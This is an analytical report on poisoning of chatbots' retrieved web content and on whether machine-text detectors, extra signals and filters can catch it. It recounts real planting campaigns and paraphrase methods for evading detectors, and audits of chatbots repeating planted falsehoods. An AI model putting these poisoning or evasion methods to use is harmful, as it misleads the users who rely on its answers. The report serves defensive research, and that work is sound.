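Training a detector on reworded text helps, but less than the usual measure, AUROC, suggests. In the Triospect tests, ImBD, which was trained on machine-rewritten text, had an AUROC of 0.82 on the reworded texts, compared with 0.63 for Fast-DetectGPT. But at a 1% false positive rate, ImBD caught 34% of those texts, only three percentage points more than Fast-DetectGPT.

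Triospect itself needs no such training. It has a small language model write two variants of each text, one that simplifies the wording and keeps the content, and one that keeps the wording and replaces the content. It then scores all three versions, on the theory that rewording changes a text's expression more than its ideas. This raised Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate on reworded texts from 31% to 44%, recovering about a quarter of the loss, but increased the time per text from 0.2 to 2.1 seconds. On a single processor of the kind used in those tests, checking the 2.7 million passages in the PoisonedRAG corpus would take 65 days instead of six.

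Detectors based on writing style lose less performance under attack. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, repeated the attack by Nicks and colleagues on newer models. Training a model to evade Fast-DetectGPT cut that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. The AUROC of a detector that compares a text's style with 100 examples of the model's writing fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and training the model to evade this detector directly was no more effective. The examples came from the same model before the attack modified it. An operator could not normally obtain such examples, but the paper reports that examples from other models also work.

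They then built a stronger paraphraser that imitates a particular human author, and it beat every detector they tried when texts were scored one at a time. Detection worked again when they averaged the scores of multiple texts from one source. Five blog posts were enough, but Reddit comments remained hard to detect even in groups of up to 50. An attacker who plants five passages for one question may never supply enough texts for this to work.

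Krishna and colleagues proposed that companies running language models store everything the models write, so that anyone with a suspicious text can search for passages with the same meaning, whatever their style. In a store of 15 million texts, the search found 97% of paraphrased passages from books and 80% of those from Wikipedia-style text, at a 1% false positive rate. Every provider would have to cooperate, and the defence cannot cover an open model on the attacker's own computer.

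Trying to evade detection takes little money or time, but it can make text easier to detect. The tools cost cents per text, and even the paraphraser by Rivera Soto and colleagues takes under six seconds. On Reddit comments, however, DIPPER, which had worked well in 2023, raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.83, and a model for imitating styles raised it to 0.92. An attacker who does not know which detector the operator runs cannot be certain that a given tool will help.

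Under good conditions, detectors still catch well over 90% of the text that careless attackers plant, which is a model's unedited first draft. But detectors also flag legitimate machine-written pages, so a flag is weak evidence even when attackers are careless, and it gets weaker as more attackers reword their text. Suppose the detector catches 95% of careless poison and 4% of reworded poison in the illustrative corpus. If half of the poison is careless, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 1.5. If less than about a third is careless, a flag is evidence that a passage is clean.

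## Real cases of planted web content and who wrote it

Experiments cannot show how much real poisoned text is machine-written, because the experimenters choose the attack. Documented cases of planted web pages are better evidence, but there are few of them, and in the largest one most of the text is copied or translated.

### A false page about hot dogs

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described an imaginary contest in South Dakota and ranked him first, ahead of real colleagues who had agreed to take part and people he had made up. He told Scientific American in the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He also wrote a page about traffic officers who excel at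 hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, listed two of the officers he had invented.

Germain says he wrote the hot dog article himself, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not have flagged it. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

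Germain succeeded because almost nobody else had written about the subject, a gap that researchers call a data void. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts supported his page by then, even though the BBC article explained that his claim was false.

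Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. It is unknown whether people or machines wrote those posts.

Authorship is also unclear in a medical case. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to screen use, and put fake papers about it online. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes ChatGPT suggesting the condition to people with sore, itchy eyes. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, also names Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. A detector would have been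 no help if the team wrote the papers by hand, and if a model drafted them, it might have flagged them along with many honest papers that a model had polished.

### Fake reviews for a wristband that did not exist

The clearest case of model-written poison is a demonstration for Chinese state television's consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". He used a program sold openly online to generate and publish reviews by fictional customers and experts, which China Media Project (2026) describes as AI-written. A popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband, and several platforms did so three days later. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that just over ten articles were enough for two AI models to rank the wristband highly.

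The demonstration was staged, but the investigation also found companies feeding promotional articles to AI systems in bulk, according to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*. China Media Project reports that three months of such services cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among an AI platform's top three recommendations.

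An authorship detector could have helped here, since the insider had no apparent reason to disguise the text. It would have needed to work well in Chinese, though, and the free detector that Visokay and colleagues tested did badly outside English. The case also suits a filter unusually well because the product was imaginary, so removing every flagged review would have correctly left the chatbot with little or nothing to recommend. For a real wristband, the same filter would also remove honest descriptions that a shop or manufacturer had drafted with a language model.

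### The Pravda network

The largest case is a group of websites known as the Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspapers called Pravda. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in *Portal Kombat* (2024). Five of its portals, aimed at Western countries, published 152,464 articles in under three months of 2023. The sites copied all of their text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. They used translation software on the agency reports. One French article gave the surname of Catherine Colonna, then foreign minister, as "The Column".

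DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) identifies several hundred portals that appear to be fully automated and to publish nothing original. This automation is easy to confuse with machine authorship. A program selects what to post and where, but the copied Telegram posts were usually written by people.

The translations are harder to classify because people supplied the content and software chose the words. An authorship detector might flag some, but improbable mistakes like "The Column" could make others look human-written. A detector would therefore probably pass much of the copied text and give unpredictable results on the rest. VIGINUM linked the sites through their shared servers, page design and code, a method that would work whether a person or a machine wrote the articles.

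### How often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the Pravda network widely known with an audit of chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, the audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that had appeared on 150 Pravda sites.

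*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic audit from April 2025, found a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from two countries, and coded the 416 answers by hand. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of questions. The academic audit used three kinds of question, and Pravda citations appeared in response to only two.

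| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad false claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims modelled on particular Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The academic researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had labelled the claim as disinformation. But they tested only four chatbots, on a single day, and used only five of NewsGuard's questions, so their audit does not show that NewsGuard's 33% figure was wrong for the ten chatbots and 15 claims it covered.

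They conclude that data voids explain the citations better than a successful campaign to "groom" language models. Both explanations can be true, because an attacker can deliberately look for a void to fill, and Germain's page succeeded by filling one. The audit suggests that a planted page is much less likely to succeed on a subject that reliable outlets have covered.

A filter that removed every Pravda page might still have left in place most of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood. At most four of them openly relied on a Pravda page, although chatbots can also use pages they do not cite. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

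Counting citations to known sites can also miss propaganda published elsewhere. Maristany de las Casas looked at the wider category of sources attributed to the Russian state and found them in a far larger share of answers. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, compared a blocklist of propaganda outlets with human judgements of search results in several languages. The list missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites.

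### Model-written filler around planted stories

CopyCop, another pro-Russian network, does use language models in bulk. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) links it to more than 300 sites created in 2025, many of them posing as local newspapers. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. Dougan told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez quote this remark in their report on Pravda, but it is better evidence of the aims behind CopyCop.

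Researchers can be unusually sure that a model wrote much of this text, because the operators published parts of their instructions to it. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 sites and found traces of these instructions on 50 of the sites. One article ended with a ten-point checklist with the model's progress marked on it. The points included rewriting the source in French, removing mentions of other media, condemning President Macron and presenting Putin favourably. About 9% of the articles contained such traces, but the count is approximate because another language model searched for them.

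Icard and colleagues also tried RAIDAR, the detector based on rewriting. Five of the seven models they used changed the CopyCop articles less than articles from the French regional press, as expected if the CopyCop articles were machine-written. One model showed no significant difference, and one changed the CopyCop articles more. Averaged over all seven models, whether an article came from CopyCop or the press explained only about 2% of the variation between articles. This effect is large enough to establish a difference between two large collections, but far too small to sort individual articles. The collections also differ in purpose and publisher, so authorship may not be the only cause. The test took over a minute of processor time per article for each model.

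Most of the model-written articles are filler. CopyCop's operators have a model rewrite ordinary news so that a site looks established, then use the site to publish a story of their own. When Recorded Future examined 35 sites aimed at American readers, only six had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media. One story accused Ukraine's president of paying journalists to attack Donald Trump, and cited a document that was almost certainly forged. In an earlier report, Recorded Future (2024) described these targeted stories as "human-produced" and said they had begun to attract significant engagement. But the operators used a model on at least one of them, an "exclusive" about Russian military plans that ended with the model's note about its own rewrite.

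Chatbots have repeated claims from this network. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false claims from Dougan's sites and collected 570 answers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Of these answers, 152 stated the claim as fact and 29 repeated it with a warning, which together give the reported repetition rate of 31.75%. Counting only the answers that stated the claim as fact, the rate is 26.7%. Some claims probably reached the chatbots indirectly. Lawfare describes how such stories spread across fringe outlets until AI systems find them in many places.

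An authorship detector would probably flag much of CopyCop's filler but could miss a targeted story written by a person. It might still help an operator who looked at whole websites, because a supposed local newspaper written almost entirely by a model deserves a closer look. But it would also flag many harmless new websites, and the fringe outlets that copy a story may have no filler.

### Text made to spoil training data

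Some opponents of AI plant bad text to target the crawlers that collect training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied three tools that website owners use for this. The tools do not target retrieval or promote a chosen answer to any question, but they show how varied deliberately planted text can be.

Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages. It generates the text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. Neighbouring words fit together, but the sentences make no sense. For example, a baseball match "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Iocaine produces strings of words, titles and links with no article. Although programs generate both kinds of text, a zero-shot detector would probably classify them as human-written, as it would other gibberish.

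Poison Fountain is more like a retrieval attack. It serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors, including a report on a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. Three annotators checked 158 of its texts and found a defect in 70% and an invented fact in 42%. It is not clear whether a language model writes the text. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for a curated collection of web pages, so a detector based on predictability might well flag it. But much of it imitates technical documentation, and genuine documentation may be just as predictable.

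A retrieval system could still collect such pages by accident. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites running tools of this kind, and a corpus built from that archive could include them.

### The machine-written share of real poison

The likelihood ratio of a flag depends on the share of poisoned passages that are machine-written, and these cases do not give a usable value for that share because it would change with the unit of counting. Pravda's 3.6 million articles in a single year outnumber the French CopyCop articles by more than a thousand to one, so a count by document would depend almost entirely on how much of Pravda's text is translated and whether translations count as machine-written. A count by campaign would give Germain's one page the same weight as a network of hundreds of sites. For a retrieval system, the relevant share is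 among the planted passages it retrieves, which none of these investigations measured.

The cases are also unrepresentative of real attacks. Germain, the Gothenburg researchers and Chinese state television planted false text so that they could publicize it. Investigators found the Russian networks because those networks were large, politically important and carelessly run. A company that quietly pays for one well-written false review, or an employee who edits a single figure in an internal document, may never be noticed. Failed attempts are missing too, except for a few that someone chose to report, such as Notopoulos's.

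Carelessness probably also makes model-written poison look more common than it is, because a leaked prompt proves that a model was involved, while a person who writes a false page leaves no equivalent trace. Journalists' experiments could have the opposite effect, since a page written by hand in 20 minutes makes a better story.

An operator could use poisoned passages found in their own system to estimate what share of poison is machine-written, but only if they found those passages without using an authorship detector. If they investigated only passages that the detector flagged as machine-written, nearly all the poison they found would be machine-written, regardless of how much human-written poison remained in the corpus.

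## Using the authorship score alongside other evidence

An operator rarely has to judge a passage by its authorship alone. The item about Tim Cook might also come from a website created last month, contradict the other retrieved passages, or open with a copy of the user's question. Each of these signals has its own likelihood ratio, and a flag too weak to act on by itself can still decide a close case.

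### Adding up weak signals

If the signals are independent among poisoned passages, and also among clean ones, their likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \sum_i \log \text{LR}_i$$

When the total is above zero, the passage is more likely to be poisoned than clean. Suppose one in 100 of the passages retrieved for questions about company bosses is poisoned. The odds start at 1 to 99, and their base-10 logarithm is −2.00. The first two rows below use invented shares. The third uses the illustrative detector from earlier, in a corpus where machines wrote all the poisoned passages and 35% of the clean ones.

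| Signal | Share of poisoned passages | Share of clean passages | LR | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts most other retrieved passages | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.90 |
| Comes from a very new website | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Flagged as machine-written | 95% | 34% | 2.8 | 0.45 |

The first two signals bring the total to about −0.1, which is a 45% chance that the document is poisoned. The flag raises the total to about 0.35, or 69%. By itself, the flag would only have raised the chance from 1% to just under 3%.

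The flag adds less if attackers disguise their text. In the earlier example, rewording half of the poisoned documents lowered the flag's likelihood ratio to 1.5. With that ratio, the final probability is only 54%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Unusual fluency is a possible fourth signal, since model-written poison tends to read smoothly, but it overlaps with the authorship flag because both reflect how predictable the text is. Suppose a fluency test picks out 90% of machine-written passages and 10% of human-written ones, whether or not they are poisoned. It then picks out 90% of the poison and 38% of the clean text, for a likelihood ratio of 2.4.

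Adding the two logarithms overstates the combined ratio. It gives 6.6, which would raise the probability in the example from 45% to 84%. Even if the two tests make their mistakes independently, both pick out 85.5% of the poisoned passages and 30% of the clean ones, a ratio of 2.85. The probability should therefore be 70%, and the fluency test has added almost nothing. More tests could not raise the ratio above 1/0.35, or 2.86, if they all measure only whether a machine wrote the text.

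To avoid this error, an operator can count how often each combination of signals occurs in poisoned and clean passages, or train a classifier on all the signals together. Both approaches need labelled poisoned passages, which are scarce outside experiments.

### What published filters combine

Three published filters for poisoned passages combine several signals, but none includes a detector of machine-written text. RAGuard, by Cheng and colleagues, splits each passage in two and uses the perplexity of the halves and the passage's similarity to the question. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) train a classifier called ML-FilterRAG on perplexity, the density of words related to the question and its answer, and how confidently a small model answers from the passage. TRIS, by Munir and colleagues,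 groups passages with a second embedding model, looks for the question in a passage's opening words, and has a language model check the claim.

ML-FilterRAG could still detect authorship indirectly, because a trained classifier can learn to treat low perplexity as suspicious. Its clean examples come from the older question sets used in most poisoning experiments, so it might then flag clean machine-written text too. RAGuard treats only high perplexity as a warning sign and accepts the low values typical of machine-written prose.

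Cheng and colleagues treat overlapping signals as independent in a theorem about RAGuard. They calculate an upper bound on the share of poison that survives by multiplying the miss rates of its three tests. But two of the tests use the same pair of perplexity scores, one score for each half of a passage. One test flags a large difference between the scores and the other flags a high value in either, so a fluent passage with two low scores passes both. If these two tests missed the same 50% of the poison, together they would still miss 50%, but multiplying their miss rates gives 25%.

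Adding signals can also make a defense weaker when any one of them can remove a passage on its own. Adding the third layer of TRIS to the first two raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the claim check, which sometimes discarded clean passages. An authorship detector that could remove passages on its own would discard about a third of the clean passages in the illustrative corpus, so it is safer to add its score to those from other signals.

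No published test appears to measure how much an authorship score adds to any of these filters. Cheng and colleagues have some of the material for one, since they added 5,000 model-rewritten texts to each of two standard collections. An experimenter could reword some of the poisoned documents, run a filter on such a collection with and without the authorship score, and compare how often the attack succeeds and how accurate ordinary answers are.

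### Different flag rates for different sources

The value of a flag depends on where the page came from. If the detector catches 95% of the poison, which is optimistic, the surveys of the web suggest roughly these values:

| Source | Clean pages flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Poisoned share of flagged pages, if 1 page in 10,000 is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection written almost entirely by people | 1% | 95 | about 1 in 106 |
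| English-language web pages of all ages | 10% | 9.5 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| New websites | 35% | 2.7 | about 1 in 3,700 |

A single flag rate for a mixed collection can mislead. In the worked example, the suspicious passage came from a very new website. Using the web-wide flag rate of 10% would raise its probability of being poisoned from 45% to 88%, while using the rate for new websites would raise it only to 69%. Using the web-wide rate is double counting again, because new websites contain more machine-written text and the operator has already counted the site's age.

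Authorship is most useful in a closed collection of human writing, such as a manufacturer's repair manuals. If the detector flags 1% of 20,000 manuals, a reviewer can check the 200 flagged documents in under four hours at a minute each. The operator needs a large enough sample to measure the flag rate. Ten flags in a sample of 1,000 clean documents are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the flag's likelihood ratio could be anything from about 50 to 200. The operator has to measure the rate again once staff begin drafting manuals with a language model.

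However, attackers plant text where publishing is easy, and adding a document to a closed collection is hard. Suppose one document in a million is poisoned in the manuals, compared with one page in 1,000 on new websites. About one in 10,500 flagged manuals would then be poisoned, compared with one in 370 flagged web pages. Even among unflagged pages from new websites, one in 13,000 would be poisoned, which is close to the rate for flagged manuals.

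A trusted web address can also carry content from outsiders. Google's spam policy gives examples of casino content on a former elementary school's site, payday-loan reviews by outsiders on an educational site, and pages that hackers add to legitimate sites. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that Google's advice to site owners on user-generated spam now also covers "tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content, or web apps". An operator should therefore set flag rates according to who can publish on each part of a site. For example, a university's course catalogue and its students' personal pages need separate rates even though they share a domain.

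### What to do with a flagged passage

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the harm it does to clean passages as well as on the odds of poison. If $C$ is the cost of applying the response to a clean passage and $B$ is the benefit of applying it to a poisoned one, the response pays when

$$\text{odds of poison} > \frac{C}{B}$$

For the new websites in the table, the odds that a flagged page is poisoned are about 1 to 3,700, so deleting flagged pages is justified only if stopping one poisoned page is worth losing about 3,700 clean ones. Gentler responses have a lower $C$, so weaker evidence can justify them.

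Deletion does the least harm when many passages contain the same fact. In tests with reworded poison on Natural Questions, the first layer of TRIS discarded about 17 of the 50 passages retrieved per question. At most five could have been poisoned, so at least 12 were clean. Yet in the main test on the same question set, the two-layer version still answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 76% without an attack. Deleting a company's notice about a product recall would do much more harm if nothing else in the collection contained the same information.

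Ranking flagged passages lower avoids that loss, since the recall notice would still come up if nothing else matched the question. On a well-covered subject, unflagged passages would take the top places and a flagged one would rarely reach the answering model. But poisoned passages also reach the model when no others compete with them. If the detector flagged all the reviews of the imaginary Apollo-9 wristband, lowering them all would leave their order unchanged, and the chatbot would still recommend the wristband.

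The system could require support from an unflagged passage by an unrelated publisher before repeating a claim from a passage flagged as machine-written. The publisher has to be unrelated because one attacker can plant several passages or run many websites. If the flagged passage is harmless, this rule would withhold a true fact that only one page reports. To reduce this problem, the system could give the answer with a note that it rests on a single source.

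Checking the claims is the only one of these automatic responses that tests whether the passage is true. Huang and colleagues, who ran the ten-round simulation, suggest checking flagged passages for accuracy and showing the correct ones to users as optional references. That would keep a lot of useful text, since about two-thirds of the search-optimized machine-written pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment were correct.

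The claim check in TRIS cut the success rate of attacks using reworded poison on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, while the other two layers and the answer itself took about a third of a second. Checking only flagged passages would save much of that time, but any poison that a person wrote or a tool disguised would go unchecked.

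This check also depends on what the language model learned in training. The model first answers the question without any passages, then looks for passages that contradict its answer. On ten questions about events after its training, it made no judgment on any passage, so it discarded no clean passages but also gave no protection. The check also keeps a contradictory passage if it gives evidence of a legitimate update. The Cook item describes a recent change of leadership, so a convincing forgery of this kind might pass. A checker that looks up outside evidence could do better, unless the attacker has planted that evidence too.

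A human reviewer can ask the uploader where a document came from or phone the company's press office, which software usually can't do. The reviewer should investigate the claim and its source rather than whether a machine wrote the passage. At a minute per passage, this is practical for the 200 flagged manuals but not for the 339,000 clean passages flagged in the illustrative corpus of a million. For an open web collection, it is more sensible to apply a second-source rule to flagged passages, and check claims in the most consequential answers, than to delete the passages.

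### Google's policy on machine-written pages

Search engines face a similar choice, and Google's current policy is to judge pages by their purpose and value. It prohibits mass-produced content made mainly to manipulate rankings "no matter how it's created". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

Examples of violations include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value, copying and automatically translating content from elsewhere, and spreading content over several sites to hide its scale. Much of what the Pravda network does fits these examples, regardless of who wrote the posts it copies.

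This approach predates the current wording. Google (2023) said that not all use of automation is spam and gave sports scores as an example of helpful automated content. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google said the rule against mass-produced content applies whether automation, people or both produce it. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover the AI-generated answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The policy now counts attempts to manipulate those answers as spam, so it can apply to a single planted page written by hand.

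*Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google told site owners it is "critical" to check the facts in machine-written text by hand before publishing it. Google announced no change to its rankings at the time. Its spam policy doesn't list the signals its automated systems use to find violations, so an authorship score could still be one of them.
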